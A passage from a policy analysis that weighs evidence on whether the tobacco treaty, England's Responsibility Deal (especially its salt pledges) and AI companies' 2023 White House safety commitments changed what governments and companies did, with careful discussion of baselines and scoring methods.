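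This is an estimate of what policies can do, and the treaty's effect includes only policies that governments would not otherwise have adopted. Suppose a smoking ban cuts smoking by 10% wherever a government enforces it. With the treaty, 60% of countries have a ban, and without it 45% would have had one. The bans cut smoking by 6% on average across all countries (0.6 × 10%), but the treaty caused only 1.5 percentage points of that (0.15 × 10%). A policy can therefore be very effective even if the treaty's effect is too small to detect.

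There is some evidence that the treaty led to more policies. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, found that countries that had ratified it earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings by 2018–2019, after allowing for income and earlier policies. For taxes, however, what governments had done before ratification did predict what they did later. The treaty may therefore have had the least influence on taxes, which Paraje and colleagues regard as the most effective measure.

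Chung-Hall and colleagues credit the treaty with rapid progress on smoke-free laws and warnings, but they rely largely on reports from the treaty's parties and do not estimate what governments would have done without it. They also report weak enforcement of tobacco laws in the vast majority of countries.

The clearest attempt to separate the two effects comes from China. *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an interrupted time series analysis of monthly cigarette sales from 2000 to mid-2017. The treaty alone, from 2006, was associated with a 0.25% fall in sales. A 2009 tax rise, which the government did not allow to reach shop prices, added a further fall of 1.3%. In late 2013, the government banned the use of public money to buy cigarettes and told officials not to smoke in public places, which added 5%.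 A 2015 tax rise that did raise prices added 10%.

The treaty may have contributed to the later measures, since Xu and colleagues say that ratification gave Chinese campaigners a "moral and legal high ground". But a strong link is doubtful, because the 2013 rules grew out of a campaign against corruption and the effective tax rise came years after ratification. The 10% figure may also be too high, because Beijing introduced a strict smoking ban around the same time and the analysis could not separate its effect from that of the tax.

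Campaigners for the treaty accepted much of the 2019 result. In *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment*, written for the Framework Convention Alliance, Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon (2019) said that negotiating and ratifying a treaty will not reduce tobacco use unless governments carry out and enforce its policies. They cite a 2011 WHO report that found low- and middle-income countries spent at most one US cent per person on tobacco control, when an effective programme would have cost about 11 cents. Governments had underfunded a binding treaty, much as they later underfunded their voluntary plans on antimicrobial resistance.

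Derek Yach, a former WHO official who helped develop the treaty, also welcomed the study. In *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), he and two colleagues pointed out that large pictorial warnings achieve little in India, where shops sell cigarettes singly. They also called for more support for "harm reduction", which usually means moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. Their foundation had received $80 million a year from Philip Morris International, which sells such products, so this recommendation needs support from other sources.

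*The effect of WHO FCTC ratification and the implementation of MPOWER measures* (2025), a newer conference abstract partly from Paraje's university, adds the missing comparison group by comparing countries that ratified with a weighted mix of countries that never did. The researchers estimate that without ratification, the ratifying countries would have had 19% more smokers aged 25 or under after ten years. This is close to the earlier estimate of 15.5% fewer smokers (1 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 1.18), but it doesn't rely only on each country's own past trend. They also found larger falls in countries that fully carried out the policies WHO recommends.

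If the result holds up in a full paper, it will be the best evidence so far that ratification made a difference. But very few countries stayed out, and those that did are unusual. Indonesia, the fifth-largest consumer of cigarettes, never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. A government that refuses a tobacco treaty may be one that would have done little about smoking anyway, and comparing countries that ratified with such governments would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

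## Did English companies change what they did after signing public health pledges?

Companies made the pledges in England's Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011, whereas governments made those on vaccination, antimicrobial resistance and tobacco. The deal's evaluators concluded that signatories were already doing most of what they promised. The evaluators had to rely largely on the companies' own documents because nobody had recorded what the companies were doing before they signed.

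Salt is an exception. National surveys measured how much salt people ate before and after 2011, and an earlier voluntary scheme run by a state agency provides a comparison.

### Who wrote the pledges

The deal began as a Conservative Party project while the party was in opposition. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019) traces it to a commission of food, alcohol, retail and fitness companies that Andrew Lansley, the party's health spokesman, convened in 2008. Dave Lewis of Unilever, which makes food and household goods, chaired the commission, and Unilever supplied the premises and secretariat. Lansley became health secretary after the 2010 election and launched the deal in March 2011, saying it would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

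Four networks, on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, drafted the pledges under a plenary group that Lansley chaired. In 2013, 16 of the plenary group's 21 members came from industry, two from the government, two from charities and campaign groups, and one from a university, according to Knai and colleagues. Eleven of the alcohol network's 15 members came from alcohol companies and their trade associations.

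According to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* (Bekker, Mays and colleagues, 2018), joining involved accepting five general commitments, signing at least one of the networks' pledges, sending in a delivery plan, and reporting on progress every year. The Department of Health published the plans and reports on a website. By March 2016, 776 organisations had joined.

Some pledges were specific. Alcohol companies promised to put unit content, drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy on over 80% of products on the shelf by December 2013, and to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market by December 2015. Others were too vague to check, such as a promise of "simple and consistent information" in pubs. Companies also pledged to "maintain" their funding for Drinkaware, an industry-backed body that informs people about alcohol. That pledge could change what they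 did only if they would otherwise have cut the funding.

Six health organisations took part in the early talks on alcohol but refused to sign: the British Medical Association, the Royal College of Physicians, the British Liver Trust, the British Association for the Study of the Liver, Alcohol Concern and the Institute of Alcohol Studies. They objected that alcohol companies had a conflict of interest, that the measures were weak, and that nobody had explained what would happen if companies broke their pledges. They were largely right about the last two. The evaluators later found that companies had not fully met the pledges on labels and on the billion units, and the companies faced no sanction.

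Most of the remaining health bodies, including Cancer Research UK, resigned in 2013, when the government dropped its plan for a legal minimum price per unit of alcohol. The two that stayed both had financial ties to the industry. The alcohol network disbanded in 2015.

Hawkins and McCambridge argue that the deal helped to keep measures such as minimum pricing off the agenda. If so, the deal was worse than no deal, because without it there would have been a law. Their evidence is 26 interviews with officials, politicians, campaigners and academics, but nobody from industry. The timing also counts against a simple version of their claim, since the government promised minimum pricing in March 2012, a year after it launched the deal. But the companies' close contact with ministers may have made it easier for the government to drop that promise.

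### Reading the companies' plans

The evaluators had no baseline or comparison group, so they used documents to estimate whether the pledges had led to additional action. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) describes the method for the physical activity pledges. Four researchers read each delivery plan independently and agreed their judgements in pairs. They gave each plan a code from 1 to 5 based on whether its actions had already happened or would have happened without the deal.

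| Code | Judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deal clearly or very likely prompted the actions | A company will start an active travel project by a set date |
| 2 | The deal may have prompted them | A company already encourages exercise and will now give it more space in its marketing |
| 3 | The actions were already under way, or had nothing to do with the deal | A company has offered gym membership and showers for years |
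| 4 | Too little information to judge | |
| 5 | The organisation sent no plan | |

An existing plan that a company carried out sooner because of the deal also counted as code 1.

The deal probably prompted 26% of the actions on food, 15% on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. The food figure may be the most generous, because Knai and colleagues say that the deal "might" have encouraged those actions but call the alcohol actions "likely" results of it.

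The method makes these shares too high. The researchers took every statement at face value, and companies had no reason to play down what they were doing for the deal. The plans also describe what organisations intended to do, and most organisations had no progress report on physical activity that the researchers could read. The available reports were hard to connect to the pledges. If companies dropped some of the new actions, the shares overstate the deal's effect even more.

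Other features could make the shares too low. A company that wants to look responsible may stress how long it has been doing something, and the researchers would then code its plan as 3 even if the deal had helped keep the programme going. Leading companies had also been discussing a partnership with Lansley since 2008. If any of them started a programme in 2009 because they expected the deal, the researchers would have counted it as business as usual.

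The shares also count actions, not their size. If 11 of 100 listed actions are new, but ten of those are posters and one is a supermarket chain cutting the strength of its own-brand beer, the 11% is almost no guide to the effect on drinking. The plans suggest that few of the new actions were as substantial as the beer change. Among 155 organisations that signed a pledge on exercise guidelines, 62% planned to pass on the guidelines' main messages. Under another pledge, 107 organisations were invited to open their facilities to the community at weekends, and none planned to.

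The figures are rough, so the difference between 11% and 15% is probably not meaningful. But the errors would have to be very large for any of the true figures to exceed 50%.

### What companies told interviewers

The evaluators also interviewed 50 people, including officials and signatories, and studied six organisations in depth. Many signatories confirmed what the documents suggested. One person from business predicted that, in a long list of pledges, "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". A case study participant said "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering". Others told Bekker and colleagues that they had been "playing it safe".

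These admissions are credible because they are embarrassing. Interviewees can also misremember and companies can exaggerate in their delivery plans, but these different errors are unlikely to lead to the same wrong conclusion.

Interviewees explained their caution by saying that companies outside the deal could benefit from it without contributing. Signatories called this an "uneven playing field". Some food companies said in the media that they would prefer regulation, because a law would bind their competitors too. A company that removes salt or sugar from a product on its own risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. This suggests that how much a signatory promises depends partly on how many of its competitors promise the same.

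The government's monitoring would not have revealed the problem because, according to Bekker and colleagues, it counted little besides pledges and organisations. A minister could therefore report growth every year even if companies had not changed what they did.

Bekker and colleagues compare the deal with All About Health, a Dutch programme in which organisations wrote their own pledges, and local charities, schools and health providers joined alongside businesses. Dutch partners gradually came to treat the pledges as part of their own work, while English partners saw them as a kind of contract with the government. The Dutch government extended its programme to 2021, while the English government wound the deal down from 2015. The comparison did not cover effects on health.

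### Salt under the Food Standards Agency

Before the deal, the Food Standards Agency (FSA), an independent state body, ran England's salt programme. In 2003 it set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 g a day to 6 g by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the FSA consulted the industry and then published targets for 85 types of food in 2006. It also ran a public campaign on salt and set up a databank of the salt content of processed foods.

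This scheme was also voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make its targets compulsory if companies did not comply.

The FSA also monitored salt intake with national urine surveys. Most of the salt people eat leaves the body in urine, so the surveys don't depend on what people remember eating or what companies say about their recipes. The best method is to collect all of a person's urine for 24 hours. A single "spot" sample is cheaper but less accurate for individuals, and tends to underestimate intake.

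*Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) used spot samples from a yearly health survey to estimate that average daily salt intake fell by 0.175 g each year from 2003 to 2007, or about 0.7 g in total. Two of the FSA's 24-hour surveys show a similar rate of decline, from 9.0 g a day in 2006 to 8.6 g in 2008.

Fewer than half of survey participants gave a urine sample in any year, and only 9% did in 2003. Weighting the results to correct for this made little difference. A bigger problem is that Millett and colleagues had no data from before the programme, so they could not test whether intake was already falling. They cite other evidence that it had been constant. If that is right, the programme coincided with a real change in the trend.

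It is less clear which part of the programme worked. The share of people who said they added salt at the table fell from 56.5% to 40.2%, but the campaign may have changed what people were willing to admit rather than what they did. Companies also changed their recipes, and breakfast cereals contained 57% less salt in 2011 than in 2004. Some of that reduction might have happened without the FSA, because cereal makers measured their own progress from 1998, five years before the programme began. Nobody has estimated how much the FSA's scheme added to what companies would have done anyway, the way Knai and colleagues did for the deal.

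### A slower fall after 2011

Under the deal, companies at first kept to the FSA's existing targets for 2012. After that, industry partners set their own, and the Department of Health relied on companies to report their progress.

In July 2019, a team that overlapped with Millett's published an interrupted time series study testing whether salt intake kept falling at the same rate after the deal replaced the FSA's programme. Before the deal, daily intake fell by 0.20 g a year among men and 0.12 g among women. From 2011 to 2014, it fell by 0.11 g and 0.07 g a year. The changes were statistically significant, although the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap slightly.

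The analysis relies on five surveys, from 2000–01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014. The first predates the FSA's programme, and only the last two date from after the deal, which started in 2011. The statistical tests allow for the limited number of people in each survey, but they can't correct for differences between surveys. For example, the 2006 survey recruited people who had already taken part in another health study, while later ones found people through random postcodes and telephone numbers. If such a difference made the 2011 figure slightly too low, the fall before 2011 would look too steep and the fall afterwards too shallow. The team got similar results when it added data from another survey, but some groups in that survey had as few as six people.

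The team then simulated England's population with salt intake falling at the old pace and at the slower pace. The slower decline produced about 9,900 more cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 more cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If it continued, the simulation projected a further 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer from 2019 to 2025. These are modelled estimates, and the extra cases cannot be identified in individual patients.

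The results depend heavily on the assumed trend. When the team assumed that the earlier decline would have levelled off gradually, the estimate of 9,900 cases fell to 6,100. The estimate for deaths from cardiovascular disease up to 2018 was 710, with a range that included zero.

### What the critics said

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* collected responses from five specialists. Alun Hughes, a professor of cardiovascular physiology, thought the work was good but said the continued decline was "impossible to verify". Tracy Parker, a dietitian at the British Heart Foundation, said the study could not explain why the decline had slowed.

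Tom Sanders, an emeritus professor of nutrition, was the most sceptical. He thought the modelled benefits were far too large for such a small change in salt intake, and he doubted the link with stomach cancer, which he attributes mainly to infection and other causes. He also argued that high blood pressure develops over decades, so eating less salt would not prevent many strokes in a few years. Sanders had declared past consultancy work and fees from food companies. Whether he is right about the biology still depends on the evidence, but his points apply only to the simulation, because the urine surveys would show the same slowdown even if salt had no effect on health.

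Francesco Cappuccio and Graham MacGregor, professors of cardiovascular medicine, supported the study's conclusion. Cappuccio agreed that the study could not establish causes, but found the result plausible because it fits other evidence that partnerships with industry need independent scrutiny.

Hughes's objection is the most important. The team assumed that average salt intake would have reached 5.8 g by 2025 without the deal. Finland, which started a salt programme in 1979, took more than 20 years to get from 12 g to 9 g, roughly where England started. No comparable experience shows that a country can keep the same pace for another 3 g.

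But the simulation may also have made the deal look better than it was. It assumed that intake would keep falling slowly after 2014. The latest official survey found no significant change between 2014 and 2018–19, when intake was 8.4 g.

### When did the decline stop?

The Wolfson Institute of Population Health's *Increased salt intake in England from 2014-18*, by another team, places the turning point later. It estimates that intake fell from 9.38 g a day in 2003 to 7.58 g in 2014, then rose to 8.39 g in 2018. The table compares the estimates. The yearly rates in its last two rows are calculated from these figures.

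| Estimate | Period | Yearly change in daily intake |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and colleagues | 2003–2007 | −0.175 g |
| 2019 interrupted time series | Before the deal | −0.20 g (men), −0.12 g (women) |
| 2019 interrupted time series | 2011–2014 | −0.11 g (men), −0.07 g (women) |
| Wolfson Institute | 2003–2014 | −0.16 g |
| Wolfson Institute | 2014–2018 | +0.20 g |

The Wolfson Institute's researchers, who include MacGregor, blame the government for handing salt policy to the food industry. But if intake fell at an average of 0.16 g a year until 2014, the decline is unlikely to have slowed in 2011. Their figures are easier to reconcile with a delayed effect, in which companies finished the recipe changes they had planned for the FSA's 2012 targets and then stopped. This is plausible, since companies don't cancel new recipes as soon as a ministry changes its policy. However, anyone who chooses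 the length of the delay after seeing the data can make almost any policy fit them.

The researchers also project that continuing the old programme would have prevented over 38,000 deaths from stroke and heart disease between 2014 and 2018. They assume that intake in 2018 would have been about 6.9 g, which is 1.45 g lower than it was.

The two teams' results and the official survey differ on whether intake fell more slowly after 2011, and on whether it rose or stayed level after 2014. All three show that intake was no lower in 2018 than in 2014, so it was still well above 6 g eight years after the original deadline.

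### Food since the deal

The last set of targets from that period expired at the end of 2017. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, reported in 2020 that companies had met only about half of the average targets for food bought to eat at home.

In *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets*, Bandy, Hollowell and colleagues (2022) combined the salt content listed on supermarket websites with sales figures for about 400 brands, so that better-selling products counted for more. Between 2015 and 2020, average salt content fell from 1.04 g to 0.99 g per 100 g. This 4.2% fall was small enough to be due to chance. Salt content fell by 16% in cereals and 1.6% in bread, but rose slightly in ready meals, soup and pizza.

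Across the five largest companies in each of nine food categories, total salt sold fell in 26 cases and rose in 19. There would probably be fewer increases if the targets were changing what the whole industry did. But a company can sell more salt without changing a recipe, by selling more food. The data also leave out restaurants and takeaways and start four years after the deal began, so they can't show what the deal changed.

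In 2020 the government set new salt targets for 2024, covering 84 categories of groceries and, for the first time, 24 categories of food from restaurants, takeaways and similar places. The government was setting the targets again, but compliance was still voluntary. In *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*, Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026) calculated that if companies had met every target, adults would have eaten 1.12 g less salt a day, which over 20 years would have prevented about 103,000 cases of heart disease and 25,000 strokes.

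This is another simulation, so it does not measure what companies did by 2024. It assumes that people would not have added salt to compensate for blander food, and the researchers could match only about a third of the restaurant and takeaway categories to foods in their survey. It is mainly useful for showing how large the benefit could be. If companies had fallen 40% short, the benefit would have shrunk by about 40%, so partial compliance with an ambitious target can bring a larger benefit than full compliance with an easy one.

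### What else changed in 2011

Several things changed at about the time industry took over the salt targets, so the handover may not be why salt intake stopped falling. A new government came to power in May 2010 and took nutrition policy away from the FSA that October, before the deal existed. Ministers stopped threatening companies with compulsory targets, and the public campaign lost support over the following years. Government and industry also shifted their attention towards sugar and calories.

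The decline might have slowed under the FSA as well, because companies presumably made the easiest cuts first. The salt content of bread fell by about 20% between 2001 and 2011 but hardly changed from 2015 to 2020. Bakers and other manufacturers say that further cuts are technically difficult, partly because salt preserves food, and some customers dislike the taste of less salty versions.

A comparison group would help separate these explanations, but there isn't a good one. The deal applied to England, and Scotland is a poor comparison because the big food companies and supermarkets sell much the same products in both. A change of policy in England would therefore affect what Scots eat.

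By 2013, 46% of the food companies' salt pledges included changing recipes, but the evaluators concluded that the deal had prompted none of those changes. The deal therefore probably did not reduce salt intake, and it is hard to see how its pledges could have increased it. If the government's change of policy did harm, it was probably by ending an FSA programme that worked. The deal is therefore best compared with that programme, because even if the deal added nothing, people could be worse off than if the government had kept the old scheme.

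The contrast between the two schemes fits the view that voluntary schemes work better when someone other than the signatories sets the targets and measures the results, and when ministers are prepared to legislate. It can't show which of these mattered most, and because both schemes were voluntary, it isn't evidence that voluntary schemes always fail. The 2024 targets suggest that setting targets independently is not enough, since Bandy and colleagues still call for effective monitoring and enforcement.

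Independent measurement is also useful whether or not it changes what companies do. Researchers can debate salt intake only because the urine surveys continued after the FSA lost control of the policy. The surveys show how much salt people ate, but not which companies were responsible. To identify the companies, Bandy and colleagues had to buy or collect data on tens of thousands of products. They recommend that the law require large food companies to report how much salt they sell.

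## Have AI companies done what they promised the White House in 2023?

The evidence on whether AI companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House comes mostly from what the companies publish about themselves. Evaluations of the Responsibility Deal also relied mostly on company self-reports. Researchers could check English food companies' salt pledges against independent urine surveys, but nobody runs a comparable survey of AI companies.

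### Eight promises

Seven companies made the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024. The table summarises the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

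| Commitment | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find faults, using outside experts as well as staff, and cover weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias |
| 2. Information sharing | Join a forum for safety standards, and work towards sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments |
| 3. Model weights | Guard the unreleased files that make up a trained model against hackers and insiders |
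| 4. Outside reports of faults | Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses, or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar ways to show that audio or images came from AI |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each major new model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests |
| 7. Societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children |
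| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI |

Where a promise mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". This exempted GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of July 2023, along with anything weaker. The White House changed this limit for the companies that signed in September, whose promises covered any model more powerful than their own best one.

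The change matters for smaller companies. Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on some scale of ability, GPT-4 scores 100, and the company then releases a model that scores 80. The September wording requires red-teaming and a public report for the new model, but the July wording requires neither. The July text also doesn't make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, a company could keep releasing models slightly weaker than the leader's best without ever being required to test them.

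The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor whether they did.

### Thirty questions about sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then wrote down what a company had to show to earn the point for each indicator.

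The scorers collected what the companies had published up to the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards (factsheets about a model). They also read documents they found with an AI search tool. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, the scorers used the company's main one, such as OpenAI's o1.

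Two of the four researchers then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. When they disagreed, all four discussed the score and settled it.

For example, to earn the point for "Establish bounties, contests, or prizes", a company needed a programme that rewarded reports of safety problems in its main model, was open to outsiders, and published enough for the public to judge it. The scorers gave OpenAI 1, citing its announcement of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report faults. Apple got 0 because its programme covered the computing system behind its AI but not the AI itself.

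The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Some of that agreement could be chance, because two people awarding points at random half of the time would agree on 50%. The scorers disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

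### Half marks on average

The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association focused on the safety of the most advanced models. IBM scored highest among the other companies, with 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

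Forum members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The scorers accepted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on information sharing, but those are worth only 2 of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points of the gap. Forum members also include the makers of the most advanced models, for which the commitments were designed, and members probably have more staff to write reports.

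| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Model weights | 3 | 17% | None |
| Outside reports of faults | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | 14 companies |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Societal risks | 4 | 55% | Google |
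| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |

The average score for model weights, 17%, is the most worrying, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 23%, with ten companies at zero. That average includes full marks for Palantir, which received all three points because it does not develop frontier models. The 17% is the better figure because it includes only points that companies earned.

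All 16 companies earned two of the points. They earned one for describing what their models can do, which companies would do anyway to sell their products. They earned the other, for joining a forum, by belonging to a consortium that a US government agency had set up.

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI came close with a $2 million fund for AI education, launched with Microsoft. The scorers refused the point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. That seems harsh, and it shows how much the scores depend on the criteria.

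### When a zero is not a broken promise

Only the first commitment, which covers red-teaming and safety procedures, and the sixth, which covers reports on new models, include a promise to publish. A company could keep the other six without telling anyone and still get a zero. IBM, for example, sells protection against insider threats but does not say whether it uses it on its own models. A zero on red-teaming does not show that a company did no testing either. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but got no point because its documents did not show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

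It can also be sensible for companies to keep security details secret, because a full account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could disclose more without much risk. This is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show that the companies that disclosed less had weak security.

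Public reporting is the fairest test because companies specifically promised to publish. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety tests that met the scorers' standard, which required tests for severe dangers, not just offensive or biased output. IBM and Nvidia had published safety tests, but none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

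Even some of these zeros may be unfair, because the promise covered only some models. The scorers assessed Salesforce on XGen, which it described in a 2023 report. If XGen was already Salesforce's best model when the company signed in September 2023, the promise did not require a report on it.

The scoring is also stricter than the commitment's wording on bounties. Companies could set up a new bounty or prize, or add AI systems to an existing programme. Wang and colleagues scored the two options separately, so five companies that did only one got half marks. If either option is enough, 50% of the companies kept this promise, not 34%.

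Other companies got points for duties that did not apply to them. The 92% for marking AI content is high partly because eight companies make no audio or images and received all four points by default. With Palantir's three points for weights, companies received at least 35 points by default. Without these points, the overall average falls only from 53% to 50% (221 of 445). But Palantir falls from 47% in the detailed scores to 30% (7 of 23), because half of its points were for duties it did not have. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be tailored to what each company does.

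### What the companies were already doing

Companies could also earn points for things they did before signing. The scorers asked their search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and their criteria did not require an action to be new. Some evidence was even older. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force on child abuse material, based on a source from 2019. Scale AI's point for stating inappropriate uses was based on a 2022 policy.

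OpenAI's bounty is the clearest case. The company earned both bounty points for an announcement made on 11 April 2023, three months before the pledge. OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws, but not for unsafe behaviour by its models. According to TechTarget, the programme's rules put the content of a model's responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further effect on security, on the grounds that safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program".

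This announcement does not appear to support either point, since the scorers' criteria required rewards for safety problems. Without the two points, OpenAI would have 23 and Anthropic would come first.

OpenAI's bounty programme offers a rough before-and-after comparison for one promise at one company. In April 2023, the bounty excluded the behaviour of OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2024, a year after the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that it still did. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, mainly with agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf). The new bounty still excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), although OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for some of them.

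The promise therefore had no visible effect on OpenAI's public bounty for at least a year. The 2026 programme could be a late effect, but OpenAI did not mention the pledge when announcing it and gave a different reason, that the ways to misuse AI change as the technology does. A company whose agents can leak customers' data also has a commercial reason to pay people who find the leaks.

Adobe had probably also started work on its promise about AI content before signing. By 2023, the coalition it had formed on labelling digital content had more than 1,500 members, who would have been hard to recruit in a few months.

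The baseline for red-teaming is weaker. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article on the July announcement, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines, but this was a quick judgement rather than a measurement. Much of the evidence behind the red-teaming scores concerns models released after the pledge, such as o1, so it cannot show whether companies tested earlier models less.

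Three of the eight companies with a point for outside red-teaming (Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI) earned it by taking part in a single event in 2023, although they had promised regular testing of every major release within scope. Scoring GPT-4 and Claude 2, the models that the July text treats as the starting level, on the same indicators could provide a proper baseline. If those models scored as well as o1 and the later Claude models, the pledge probably added little at OpenAI and Anthropic.

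### Did signing make a difference?

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, the September signatories 45% and Apple 13%. Wang and colleagues think the first companies scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean they had less to change. They doubt that time since signing explains the gap, because the July and September groups had both had over 15 months to act and publish. Inflection's score of only 37% fits their explanation, since it signed in July but was not one of the leading developers.

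The scores cover only companies that had signed, so there is no comparison group. Mistral AI and xAI did not sign, though both made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. If they had scored about 50% on the same questions, that would suggest that the White House commitments made little difference. A score of 15% would be a reason to look further into whether the commitments had an effect, though companies that decline to sign may already be less interested in safety.

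The 53% is therefore an estimate of how much of the commitments the companies had visibly fulfilled, and it could be the same whether the commitments caused all of the activity or none. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a study of "impact and efficacy", but their method can't show what the commitments caused. They recognise this problem and suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to clarify whether the companies "changed their actions relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments".

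Such a report would help, but a company would still have to judge what it would have done without the commitment, which even candid respondents to the influenza survey could not do. It would be more useful, and harder to get wrong, for the company to publish a report of its existing practices on the day it signs.

### What reviewers and companies said

A year after the companies made the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, which summarises the magazine's article, companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but it was not clear what the commitments had changed.

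Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks. He thought the wording was so vague that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models arguably complied. A yes-or-no score can hide this weakness, because a narrow programme earns the same point as a broad one.

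He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitment asked companies to give this risk "significant attention". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test for self-copying specifically but did test for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a step towards it. This is a reasonable defence of Meta's safety work, but the hacking tests did not directly address the risk named in the commitment.

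The depth of testing is even harder to judge from company documents. Transformer cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The account came from a whistleblower, so an assessment based only on what companies publish would miss it.

Eight of the 16 companies have published accounts of how they are meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic's 2024 web page, which matched each commitment to what the company was doing, but some of the other accounts give the companies too much credit. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing documents about its models, but the scorers counted only information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether it covered the company's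 AI systems.

### The commitments in 2026

President Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in 2025 but not the voluntary commitments, which formally still stand. It is less clear how much companies heed them. By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed the removal, also found that separate Biden-era promises about sexual images were still there.

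Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The company's later conduct is broadly consistent with this. In July 2026, Anthropic still reported outside testing of its models, bug bounties for safety problems and a published report on each new model family. Removing the text doesn't seem to have ended these practices, but it made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments.

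The commitments could also lapse without any company withdrawing. They were to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Anthropic now has a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, the protection of model weights and safety incidents, which overlaps with some of the 2023 promises but not with those on bounties or children. The White House text does not specify who decides when regulation has covered enough, or whether a state law counts. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, so it does not settle the matter.

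## Did the Seoul summit lead AI companies to publish safety frameworks?

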